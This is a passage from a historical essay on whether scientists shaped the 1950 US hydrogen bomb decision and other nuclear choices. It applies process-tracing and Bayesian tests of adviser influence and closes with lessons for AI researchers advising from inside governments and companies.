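Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. They conclude that the Super originated among scientists, a few of whom had kept the idea alive since the war and then brought it to politicians, but they think scientists did not sway Truman or Acheson. They also find that the armed forces did not lobby very hard before January 1950, and that the weapons laboratories did not play a powerful role in the basic debate.

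These conclusions are compatible, because scientists can present a president with a choice without affecting what he chooses. Truman could have asked his question about the Russians without hearing from either group. His views also explain why the opponents' best technical arguments had so little effect. DuBridge could show that the Super offered only a modest benefit for the resources it required, but Truman and the chiefs did not want the Soviets to be the only ones who had it.

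Schilling (1961) subtitled *The H-Bomb Decision* "how to decide without actually choosing". The phrase fits what Truman approved on 31 January, which left open how many bombs to make, how fast to work and what to use them for. The opponents still had very few chances to influence policy, because Acheson already recognised that the government would soon want to make the bomb if scientists showed it was feasible. The March order settled most of the remaining questions. Lilienthal obtained a broad review of military and diplomatic policy, which he had hoped would delay the Super, but it became NSC 68, which argued for a rapid American military build-up.

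In *Super Bomb*, Young and Schilling (2019) use interviews with more than sixty participants to argue that the conflict over the hydrogen bomb grew out of the separate interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. They say people were often really arguing about whether bombing cities was moral or effective, and about the role of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would carry out the bombing. After January 1950, opponents of the hydrogen bomb moved on to quarrels over battlefield nuclear weapons and air defence.

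Much of this explanation fits Conant, who worried that relying on the Super would distract the country from conscription and from building up conventional forces in Europe. It explains less well who took which side. The AEC's commissioners disagreed with each other, as did two successive heads of the same State Department office, and Oppenheimer changed his position in nine days while running the same committee. Organisational interests explain the length of the dispute better than they explain Truman's decision.

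### Bundy's missed chance

Bundy's 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books is the best-known argument that better advice could have led to a different decision. He thought Truman made the right choice between the options presented to him. A president who believed the Soviets could build the Super had to develop it if the only alternative was to give it up whatever they did.

But Truman had another option that nobody showed him. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device large enough to release detectable debris into the atmosphere. Stalin would not accept inspectors on Soviet territory, but this agreement, unlike the American plan of 1946 for international control, would not have needed them. Scientists could have continued theoretical work. Neither country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the other would probably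 detect the test. The proposal had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to make the weapon.

Bundy admitted that he had worked out the details with hindsight, but he found the essential idea in Fermi and Rabi's opinion. They had written about a pledge not to develop the weapon and had mentioned detecting tests as a way to check it. He thought that one more discussion could have turned this into a test ban, and he gave several reasons why that discussion never took place:

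- **Secrecy.** Kennan was Acheson's senior adviser on the subject, but he never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman also wanted to act before a public debate began, which left little time for new ideas.
- **Polarisation.** Bundy suspected that disgust with the lobbying by Strauss, Lawrence and Teller had pushed Oppenheimer into total opposition. Lilienthal distrusted Strauss so much that he did not look for a compromise either.
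- **Narrow staff work.** Truman's naval aide had suggested that people like Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant assist the committee of three. The officials who did the work instead were less eminent and less independent.
- **The GAC's reluctance to lobby.** Its members accepted strict secrecy and went home. Nobody is known to have asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea, and Rabi later regretted leaving the lobbying to the other side.

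He also blamed the mood of the Cold War and Truman himself, who never asked for better options than racing ahead or falling behind.

Bundy slightly overstated the GAC's silence. Galison and Bernstein point out that Oppenheimer lobbied too, through official channels that the Super's supporters did not have. Part of the trouble was that he and Conant took Acheson the majority's proposal instead of Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Acheson objected to disarming by example, but the pledge depended on the Soviets joining, so he would have found it harder to dismiss. At this point, different advice probably had its best chance of changing what Truman heard. But it might still have failed, because Acheson thought more military power would strengthen his diplomacy, and Oppenheimer himself warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 one would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready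 in time.

Bundy had his own interest in the question. He had become a friend of Oppenheimer's, and his essay ended by calling for a comprehensive test ban. But he was careful not to claim that Stalin would have accepted the offer.

### York's case that waiting was safe

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's majority and the Soviets had gone ahead regardless. He began with the dates and sizes of the actual tests.

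| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb design, too big to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb, with no fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, but not a superbomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that an aircraft could carry |
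| 23 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First superbomb | A few megatons | Comparable design to Bravo |

In a superbomb, a small fission explosion sets off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Joe 4 used a large amount of fissionable material to burn a modest amount of fusion fuel, so it could not be scaled up in the same way. York argued that even without a Super programme, the United States would have tested King by November 1952, and so would already have had a bomb at least as powerful as Joe 4.

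York then imagined a worst plausible case, in which the Soviets tested their superbomb in November 1955, as they did. American scientists would have detected Joe 4 in August 1953, and the government would have started a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, the United States would have held its equivalent of the Mike test in April 1956, five months after the Soviet test. York thought it could have come as early as September 1955, because by 1953 scientists would have had better computers and the results of the booster tests. He considered a gap of a few months unimportant, since a country needs years after its first test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States could build them faster than the Soviets.

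York thought it more likely that, without the Mike test, the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The Soviets learned from the test that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked.

The American programme succeeded because Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in early 1951 of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel, rather than simply heating it. York's weakest assumption is that someone would have had this idea on a similar schedule after 1953, which nobody can know. Even if the Americans had taken a year or two longer, they would still have had a large stockpile of atomic bombs.

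Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it failed politically, because a president who had refused to build the Super and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible damage at home. This is a strong objection to unconditional restraint but a weaker one to a conditional offer. In a Gallup poll around the time of Truman's announcement, 73 per cent of Americans supported developing the bomb, but about half also wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for an agreement first, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

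### What Stalin would have done

Oppenheimer told Alvarez, during the weekend the GAC met, that if the United States did not build the Super, the Soviets would not either. The Soviet record gives little support for this. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated, and thought they might have decided to go ahead before Truman did. York dates the start of both countries' high-priority programmes to about the same time.

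Stalin, as Holloway describes him in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, would have been hard to convince. He regarded the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, and two weeks later he ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. He feared that the Americans would use their bomb to put pressure on him, and avoided compromise because he thought it would look weak. He might well have seen an American offer of a test ban as a trick. But a ban would not have depended on his good intentions in the way that unilateral restraint did, and nobody tested his reaction by making the offer.

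Holloway's evidence gives more support to the argument that waiting would have been safe. The Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a third atomic bomb until 28 December 1949. The GAC majority was right that the United States could rely on its existing weapons for the next few years.

York also hoped that the superbomb might have been delayed until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control, though he gave this much less than an even chance. But the tests themselves helped to alarm the leaders, who might otherwise have felt less need for an agreement. Eisenhower was troubled by the report on Mike, and Churchill wrote to him in March 1954 that four or five of the new bombs could obliterate several million people in London.

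### The attempt to stop the first test

Most of the opponents had given up by 1952. The Korean War had made the Soviet threat seem more urgent, and Teller and Ulam's design, which Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet", had made the bomb look practical. Bethe had refused to work on the Super in 1950, partly because of a long conversation with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what the world would be like after a war fought with it. He now joined the work, having always said he might if the Soviets seemed likely to get the weapon first.

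In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel to study arms control, with Oppenheimer and Bush as members and Bundy as secretary. Galison and Bernstein report that the panel surprised Acheson by trying to prevent the Mike test planned for that autumn. The members argued that the country would be safer if nobody tested thermonuclear weapons, and that there might still be time for an agreement with the Soviets. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar proposal three years earlier, but now an organised group supported it.

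The panel's request failed completely. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon, and even Smyth, who had voted against it in 1949, was thinking about how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Bush took his case privately to Acheson but not to Truman. The panel was asking the government to stop a project that was about to succeed, whereas in 1949 the government had not yet committed to the Super.

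Historians disagree about whether Truman wanted a shorter delay, until after the November election. According to Galison and Bernstein, he tried to postpone the test to keep it out of the campaign, but gave up when AEC advisers said that even a short delay would be too wasteful. Bundy wrote that Truman disliked the suggestion because it would let politics affect national security. If Galison and Bernstein are right, even the president could not easily postpone the test by a few days.

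### What dissent cost Oppenheimer

Some supporters of the Super believed that Oppenheimer was still obstructing it after Truman had decided. They had a little evidence. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, was struggling to recruit theorists and complained that Oppenheimer was only "neutral". But Oppenheimer also encouraged the physicist John Wheeler to start a second group at Princeton. The larger problem was that the original design did not work, as calculations by Ulam and Fermi showed in 1950.

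In the spring of 1952 several chemists wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the GAC. One was Farrington Daniels, who had organised the Chicago poll in 1945. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military responsibilities, but did not accuse him of disloyalty. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer.

The next year William Borden, McMahon's former aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the Super. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, held a hearing in 1954 and withdrew his clearance that June. All eight hostile witnesses had supported the Super in 1949. But von Neumann, Bradbury and Karl Compton, who had also wanted the bomb, defended him.

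Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, said that Oppenheimer's opposition to the Super was irrelevant, but he also held that anyone advising on such matters must sincerely believe that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons. Bundy said that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. Bundy also thought that much of the hostility to Oppenheimer came from the Air Force, which saw his support for battlefield weapons and air defence as competition for money and nuclear material. This fits Young and Schilling's account of the wider conflict. The lesson for other advisers was that they could later lose their access for giving unwelcome advice in secret.

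### How the four views fare

Truman's decision supports part of the ratification view. He had largely made up his mind before his committee reported, and scientific advice did not change it. But the GAC unanimously opposed developing the bomb, which should have been a serious problem if officials needed eminent scientists to give them cover. Truman got the support he needed from the Joint Chiefs and Acheson instead.

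The view that scientists drove weapons forward better explains why the question arose when it did. Strauss and the Berkeley physicists brought forward the GAC's meeting and helped to alarm McMahon. But advocates of this view cannot credit them with Truman's answer unless they can show that he would otherwise have accepted a world in which only the Soviets had the weapon. Scientists made a larger difference after the decision, when Teller and Ulam found a design that worked. Truman's 1950 order could not have produced a hydrogen bomb without an idea of that kind.

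Bundy's explanation, that advice goes only as far as a president demands, fits Truman's lack of curiosity but is less convincing as a prediction of what another president would have done. Eisenhower wanted to limit testing and had Oppenheimer's warnings, but in June 1954 he reluctantly accepted advice from Strauss and the Joint Chiefs against stopping thermonuclear tests.

The opponents had almost no chance to appeal to the public before the decision, because Truman had forbidden government scientists to speak about the Super. Three days after his announcement, Bethe, Weisskopf and ten other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use hydrogen bombs first. On 12 February Einstein, Oppenheimer and Bethe discussed the weapon on a television programme with Eleanor Roosevelt. Truman watched it and told Lilienthal that the country needed people with great intellects but had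 to balance them with other kinds of people.

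## What evidence would show that an insider changed a decision

Historians know the hydrogen bomb decision in unusual detail, including the length of Truman's last meeting about it, but they still disagree about how much the scientists mattered. This is partly because historians rarely say in advance what a document would have to contain to change their minds. Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem, and some of their methods also apply to scientific advisers.

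According to Andresen and Gulbrandsen's *The Role of Green NGOs in Promoting Climate Compliance*, studies of environmental groups have often confused influence with access, activity or resources. Betsill and Corell's *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001) proposed a stricter standard, under which a group has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes how negotiators behave.

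### Five tests

Process tracing means following a cause through its documented steps to the outcome. For a scientist advising a government, it suggests five tests:

1. The advice reached the person deciding before that person chose.
2. The decider's position moved towards the advice afterwards.
3. Records from the time give the advice as a reason.
4. Other causes would not have been enough to produce the same decision.
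5. Similar cases without the advice came out differently.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence into four kinds by how much it supports or weakens an explanation, with examples from a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. In the story, the dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the visitor. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but its absence only slightly weakens it. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. In social science, a single piece of evidence rarely does that, so researchers usually have to combine several.

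Timing is a hoop test: advice must reach decision-makers before they decide in order to influence them, but arriving in time doesn't prove that it did. Szilard's petition fails this test because neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Historians can easily be too generous in judging that a document passes. The National Archives copy of the report by Franck and colleagues is in the Harrison-Bundy File, named after two of Stimson's assistants, which shows where somebody filed it but not who read it. Advice can also arrive too early. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* mentions a 1960 NASA report that stressed the need to limit the noise of a supersonic airliner at takeoff and landing. Officials had forgotten this advice by the time they chose the engines.

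The timing test also requires an identifiable decision-maker and date, and the decision to use the bomb in 1945 had neither. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, points out that Truman never signed an order to use the bomb. The closest thing to one was a directive of 25 July, which Stimson approved and the acting army chief of staff sent.

An adviser can have influence without changing the decider's position, so such a change can't serve as another hoop test. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, notes that a lobby may work hard merely to prevent a worse result, because rival lobbies are pushing the other way. Primack and von Hippel thought that PSAC did this for Eisenhower and Kennedy by helping them stand up to the Pentagon and AEC experts who predicted disaster whenever a test ban looked possible. If so, PSAC may have had the most influence when the president's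 position did not change, and a historian has to ask how that position would have changed without PSAC's advice.

A record that gives the advice as a reason for the decision comes closest to conclusive evidence, provided that it was written at the time and not meant to impress anyone. Eisenhower's retreat from a complete test ban during Kistiakowsky's briefing of July 1959 is a good example, because he drew his conclusion from figures his adviser had just given him. Public explanations are much weaker evidence, since an official may cite a scientist because the scientist is respectable.

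To test whether other causes would have been enough, a historian needs a specific counterfactual. "What if the scientists had opposed the bomb?" is too vague, because it could refer to four physicists on a panel or to a strike at Los Alamos. The historian should change one thing, say when it changes, and consider who else might have given the same advice, since advice can be essential even when the adviser is replaceable. The historian should also define the decision precisely, because advice that could not have prevented the bomb's use might still have changed the target or the warning.

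Comparisons with similar cases usually provide only weak evidence, because there have been few nuclear decisions and they differ in too many ways. Historians also choose the dramatic ones. Dür makes the same complaint about lobbying research, where case studies favour the conflicts that attract the most public attention. Histories of nuclear decisions therefore probably leave out scientists who quietly talked a department out of a bad idea.

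### Why advice and outcome can agree

The simplest way to measure influence is to compare what an adviser wanted with what the government did. Political scientists call this preference attainment. Dür thinks it tends to overestimate influence, because it is hard to rule out other reasons why an outcome might match someone's wishes. For example, the Scientific Panel of 1945 would score nearly perfectly on this measure, even though the plan it endorsed was going ahead anyway.

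Officials often choose advisers who share their politics, which makes influence harder to show. If a president who wants a test ban appoints a scientist who wants one, their later agreement is weak evidence that either persuaded the other. But scientists might have helped to put that president in office, or helped a like-minded colleague get the adviser's job. Dür counts influence over the choice of decision-makers as influence, and a study that starts after the appointment will miss it.

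It would help to know how often people get what they want without asking for it. Research on lobbying has mostly ignored this, according to *Structural lobbying power* (2026). That paper used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to study groups that lobbied little or not at all. Nobody has a comparable figure for physicists.

Measures of agreement can also underrate people with extreme aims. One method compares advisers in pairs and ranks higher the one whose position was closer to the final decision. Dür objects that this ignores how far each adviser moved the decision. An adviser who asks for a ban on all nuclear tests and gets a ban on most of them could rank below one who wanted exactly that compromise and did nothing to bring it about.

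Scholars also have no agreed standard for judging influence. Dür describes a case study of a forum of oil companies that helped stop the European Union from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills. The study concludes that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted. Historians face the same choice in judging Wiesner's influence, because the seismic threshold that Kennedy dropped in 1962 could be called a technicality or the point on which the whole offer depended.

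### Memoirs, thanks and blame

Testimony can explain what a document leaves out, but witnesses have interests that can bias their accounts. Lobbyists often claim to have had influence, and officials often deny being influenced. In a survey on European trade policy that Dür helped to run, campaign groups said that business had the real influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups. Teller's admirers and enemies both had reasons to exaggerate his influence on Reagan, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than it seems.

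Malloy gives an example of how much a memoir can differ from the record. On 29 May 1945 officials discussed softening the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, and Stimson advised waiting. He later explained that the fighting on Okinawa was going badly and that a concession might have looked weak. No account written at the time gives Okinawa as the reason. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, noted only undisclosed military reasons. Stimson wrote in his diary that the meeting was awkward because he could not discuss the atomic bomb in front of some of the people there.

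A historian with only the later explanation would have concluded that a battle caused the delay, when the bomb did. Stimson was not necessarily lying, since people commonly let later knowledge alter their memories or connect unrelated events into a story. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) traces the common account of Truman's decision largely to Stimson's 1947 article.

Sincere gratitude, like Gorbachev's towards the Pugwash scientists, can still be poor evidence of what a leader would have done without their help. Asking experts instead of participants does not fully solve the problem because, as Dür points out, experts may repeat what they have read in earlier studies.

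### Gaps in the record

Wellerstein criticizes historians for filling gaps in the record, and he tries to avoid doing so in his own work. In *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (2026), the interview with Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, he describes going back over every documented contact between Truman and the planning of the atomic bombings without assuming there were others. He accepts that some contacts went unrecorded, but thinks guessing at them works only if historians have the context completely right.

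Malloy writes that officials almost certainly discussed the strike order with Truman before approving it. Wellerstein has found no evidence that Truman saw it, and thinks Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have believed he wanted or needed to. Malloy's guess is reasonable if Truman was following the operation closely, but Wellerstein argues that he was not.

Gaps in the record can also hide influence. If a historian requires a document for every step, an adviser who made his case in private will seem to have had no influence, so Dür expects strict process tracing to underestimate influence. The problem is severe for nuclear weapons because secrecy meant that the most important conversations were often the least likely to be recorded.

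Wellerstein sees a bias towards scientists in his own field, and the surviving papers add to it because eminent scientists kept their letters and universities were glad to have them. His book on Truman includes only a few scientists, and he has wondered whether it counts as history of science. He started by asking what Truman knew about the bombings, and he thinks this question changes the answers to many others.

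Wellerstein also warns against treating knowledge as something a person simply has or lacks. He cites the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that the discovery of oxygen did not happen at a single moment. A president's understanding of a weapon may likewise have no clear starting point. Comparing several versions of one text can help in such cases. Wellerstein (2018), in *A “purely military” target*, follows Truman's changing language about Hiroshima through drafts of a speech, which can show a change in Truman's thinking that nobody wrote down.

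### Influence that leaves no trace

A group can influence a decision before anyone meets to make it. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate how the farm lobbies will react to any reform. The lobbies then have little need to act, so a researcher who counts letters and meetings will conclude that they had no effect. A weapons laboratory might benefit in the same way if officials never propose a test ban because they expect its director to oppose one. This would be influence in the ordinary sense, since the decision would have been different without the director, but not under Betsill and Corell's definition, because he told nobody anything.

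Reagan's speech on missile defence is a rare case where there is evidence that a leader's expectation of advice affected a decision. He reportedly avoided the usual channels because he expected the government's experts to object. The objections he expected changed how he made the decision, but the experts had less say over the result.

Technical work can also narrow the options. Malloy argues that Los Alamos, for technical reasons, gradually settled on a weapon best suited to destroying cities. By December 1944 William Parsons, who ran its ordnance division, was asking only which Japanese city to bomb first. At its first meeting, in April 1945, the Target Committee called for targets in large urban areas at least three miles in diameter. Stimson did not turn to targets until late May. The bomb's designers may therefore have influenced its use more than the four physicists whom Stimson consulted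 did, even though no minutes record the designers advising him to bomb a city.

Historians can best find this kind of influence in early drafts, abandoned proposals and staff notes about what a particular person would accept. They can also check whether officials raised an idea more freely after the person they feared had left.

### Weighing testimony against a record

Dür recommends combining methods. One version compares people's accounts of their own influence with other people's accounts of it and with what the researcher can trace. But the results may conflict, and then someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

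Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh such evidence. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advise researchers to ask how likely the evidence would be if an explanation were true, then ask the same for each rival explanation. The comparison matters more than any single answer. They also treat testimony as the fact that a particular person said something. Suppose a president's aide says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president won over the public. If the aide's colleagues had bribed Congress, the aide might well tell the same story.

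Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a scientist's advice was decisive (the numbers here are invented). The president's aide later says that the scientist changed the president's mind. The historian thinks the aide would be 80 per cent likely to say this if the advice was decisive, and 60 per cent likely if it was not, because aides are polite and the scientist is famous. In 100 such cases, the advice would be decisive in 30, and the aide would give this testimony in 24 of them. The aide would also give it in 42 of the other 70. The advice was decisive in 24 of the 66 cases with this testimony, so the historian's estimate rises only to about 36 per cent.

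Suppose instead that the historian has no testimony but finds a private note from the day of the decision that gives the advice as the reason. Few decisions leave such a note, so the chance of finding one is 40 per cent if the advice was decisive and 5 per cent if it was not. The historian would find a note in 12 of the 30 cases where the advice was decisive and 3.5 of the 70 where it was not, so finding one raises the probability that the advice was decisive from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent. With both the testimony and the note, the probability is about 82 per cent, as long as the aide had not seen or heard about the note.

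The note is as strong as the testimony of seven or eight witnesses like the aide, if those witnesses are independent of one another. Witnesses who have read each other's memoirs provide much weaker evidence. If the historian fails to find a note, their belief falls only to about 21 per cent, and it falls less if the relevant files remain closed.

Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring evidence in decibels. The note has odds of eight to one in its favour, or about 9 decibels, while the testimony has little more than 1 decibel. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, or odds of a thousand to one, which hardly any evidence in the history of nuclear advice comes near.

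The result also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent would be at 47 per cent after finding the note, while someone who began at 50 would be at 89. Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary. The argument for using them anyway, which *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) credits to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, is that historians already make these judgements without showing them. Stating the numbers at least lets two historians who disagree find out whether they started from different beliefs or read the same note differently.

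Real cases also have more than two possible explanations. "The advice was not decisive" might mean that the president had already decided, or that the generals persuaded him, and the same document could be likely in one case and unlikely in the other. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on naming the rival explanations. In a 2019 addendum, Collier adds that these need not exclude each other. Soviet leaders, for example, might have needed both a failing missile defence and a persuasive physicist before they would sign a treaty.

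### The tests applied to five decisions

The table applies the tests to one piece of advice for each decision, usually the one most likely to have helped produce the outcome.

| | 1945: Hiroshima | 1950: hydrogen bomb | 1963: test ban | 1972: ABM Treaty | 1983: SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Scientific Panel endorses use | Strauss, Lawrence and Teller urge the Super | Wiesner urges a ban | Soviet scientists urge limits on ABMs | Teller says defence is feasible |
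| Reached the decider in time | Yes, if Stimson decided | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Position moved | No | Unclear | On terms, in 1962 | Yes, after 1967 | Partly |
| Given as a reason at the time | Only as support for the plan | No, the Soviet threat was | No clear record | Indirect signs | Diary shows interest only |
| Other causes not enough | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Unclear | Fails on timing |
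| Similar cases differed | No close match | No close match | Weak support from Eisenhower's first term | No close match | No close match |
| Verdict | Ratification | Influence on when the debate began | Influence on the 1962 offer, little on the treaty | Influence plausible but unproven | Influence on belief in the idea, not on timing |

The verdict on 1945 would change if someone found a note from that June in which Stimson said he would recommend a demonstration if the physicists could design one. That would mean the Panel's answer had ruled out a demonstration that Stimson was willing to recommend. Minutes of the Panel's discussion would be less useful, because they could show how long its members spent on the question but not what Stimson would have done with a different answer.

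For the 1950 decision on the Super, the largest gap in the evidence is what Truman thought in October 1949, before the Joint Chiefs gave him their opinion. If he was reluctant then and changed his mind after reading Strauss's memorandum, the Super's supporters did more than speed up the debate. A record of someone explaining Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge to him would help historians judge the opponents' influence. If he heard the proposal and rejected it, Bundy's claim that a chance was missed would be much weaker.

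The most useful records on the 1963 treaty would be Soviet, because it was Khrushchev who changed his mind that spring. Notes showing that he relied on his own scientists would mean that advisers played a much larger part in the treaty than is now apparent, though not the American advisers who usually get the credit. The case for Wiesner's influence would be stronger if a record showed that Kennedy was about to abandon the talks in 1961 or 1962 and Wiesner talked him out of it.

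The conclusion about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the easiest to overturn. It depends on what Soviet leaders said to each other between the summer of 1967 and the end of 1970, especially about whether they could still build a useful missile defence. Minutes showing that they thought they could, and that they gave it up because the academicians had warned of an arms race, would be about the strongest evidence of influence that historians are likely to find.

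For SDI, the notes for the chiefs' briefing of Reagan are important evidence. If they repeat arguments that Teller had made to Admiral Watkins over lunch, Teller would have an indirect part in the timing as well. But if evidence showed that Reagan already believed before his 1967 visit to Livermore that the country could and should defend itself against missiles, Teller would have reinforced that belief rather than created it.

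## What the nuclear record implies for AI researchers who advise from inside

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn lessons from nuclear history for more than a decade, but few have examined whether scientists influenced that history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear past to make recommendations about AI. Most of them discuss strategies, treaties or agencies that governments should copy or avoid. Scientists' influence comes up mainly in a handful of works on the 1930s and 1940s.

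Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful despite their many differences, because we also learn something when we find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This argument is less helpful to a researcher deciding whether to become an adviser. The differences matter more for that decision, because the researcher needs to know whether today's officials and executives respond to advice as presidents did.

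### Who tests influence and who assumes it

Katja Grace came closest to testing the claim that Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. People had cited him as an example of this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to check whether it was true. In April 2014 Grace asked the historian Alex Wellerstein what Szilard had intended, and *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* records their conversation. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which are mixed.

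Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Grace blames that paper for several countries' weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also found that the committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

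*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes one of Szilard's successes, persuading Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite badly and relied on heavy water instead, which was vulnerable to attack. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced this choice. But he adds in a footnote that Soviet scientists published accurate figures in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. The Germans might therefore have missed Fermi's paper too.

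Elsewhere Ord assumes that the scientists had influence. He writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt to bring the Soviets in and that Churchill then blocked the plan, but Bernstein thinks Roosevelt was only humouring Bohr. Ord also lists individuals who seem to have changed the bomb's history. He admits that the list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and who turned out to matter, so a new adviser cannot learn from it what to expect. Overall, he judges that the scientists had some notable successes but did not obviously do good on balance.

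Ord's best-supported lesson is that secrets leak quickly. Soviet spies obtained key ideas roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, and had a summary of the MAUD report at about the same time as American scientists. He infers that nobody should plan to build a very powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards, because rivals would be close behind. Researchers therefore need to work on safety and capability at the same time.

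*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In early 1946 a committee under Acheson and Lilienthal asked a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer for a plan. The consultants proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, including the raw materials. Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy at the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

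Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts have significant power over both proposals and policy. Oppenheimer's influence on a proposal is a good example. The others working on the plan knew almost nothing about atomic energy, so he taught them and then largely wrote it. But the plan relied heavily on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Other scientists and Groves soon attacked this as impractical, and they were right. An adviser who is the only expert in a group can be very influential, but nobody else in the group can catch their mistakes.

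The evidence that scientists had power over policy is weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe call the Scientific Panel instrumental in determining how the United States would use the bomb, although the Panel endorsed a plan that was already going ahead. They also argue that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed a mortal danger to him. If they are right, Oppenheimer changed the terms of the American offer, but it would probably have failed on any terms.

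### The case for working inside

Some researchers who worry about AI take jobs in defence, intelligence or leading AI companies, hoping to make decisions there safer. The most obvious reason is access to decision-makers. Truman never saw Szilard's petition, whereas the four physicists on the Scientific Panel took less than three weeks to help change the Interim Committee's mind about informing the Soviets.

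Insiders can also prepare a plan before their leader wants one. Eisenhower could not answer the AEC's objections to a test moratorium until Bethe's working group and the Geneva experts had finished their work. Zaidi and Dafoe found that after Hiroshima, governments discussed and even adopted proposals that would normally have looked naive. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, but it could close within months, so officials would probably choose from plans already written.

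Officials may also lack basic facts. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 one group of American war planners assumed the country had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven. Scientists had predicted more accurately than Groves how soon the Soviets would get the bomb. AI companies test models that nobody outside has seen, so their employees may learn of a dangerous ability months before any official does.

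Working on a technology can give someone standing to argue for limits on it later. Bethe helped build both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, which probably made it harder for the AEC to dismiss him when he reported on a test ban in 1958.

Insiders tend to be confident of their influence. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues sent questionnaires to twelve decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society, and most felt able to change their organisations. But the study did not check whether they had done so, and people are poor judges of their own influence.

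### The case against

An organisation can hire respected safety researchers, listen to them politely and leave its plans unchanged. Their presence may still reassure regulators, customers and other employees. This risk is greater for AI than it was for the secret atomic project, because a company can publicly name its safety staff when it releases a model.

Insiders may also speed up what they fear. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* argues that this was the main effect of scientists' work on the atomic bomb. They believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany did not attempt a comparable project. Belfield thinks their efforts may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance.

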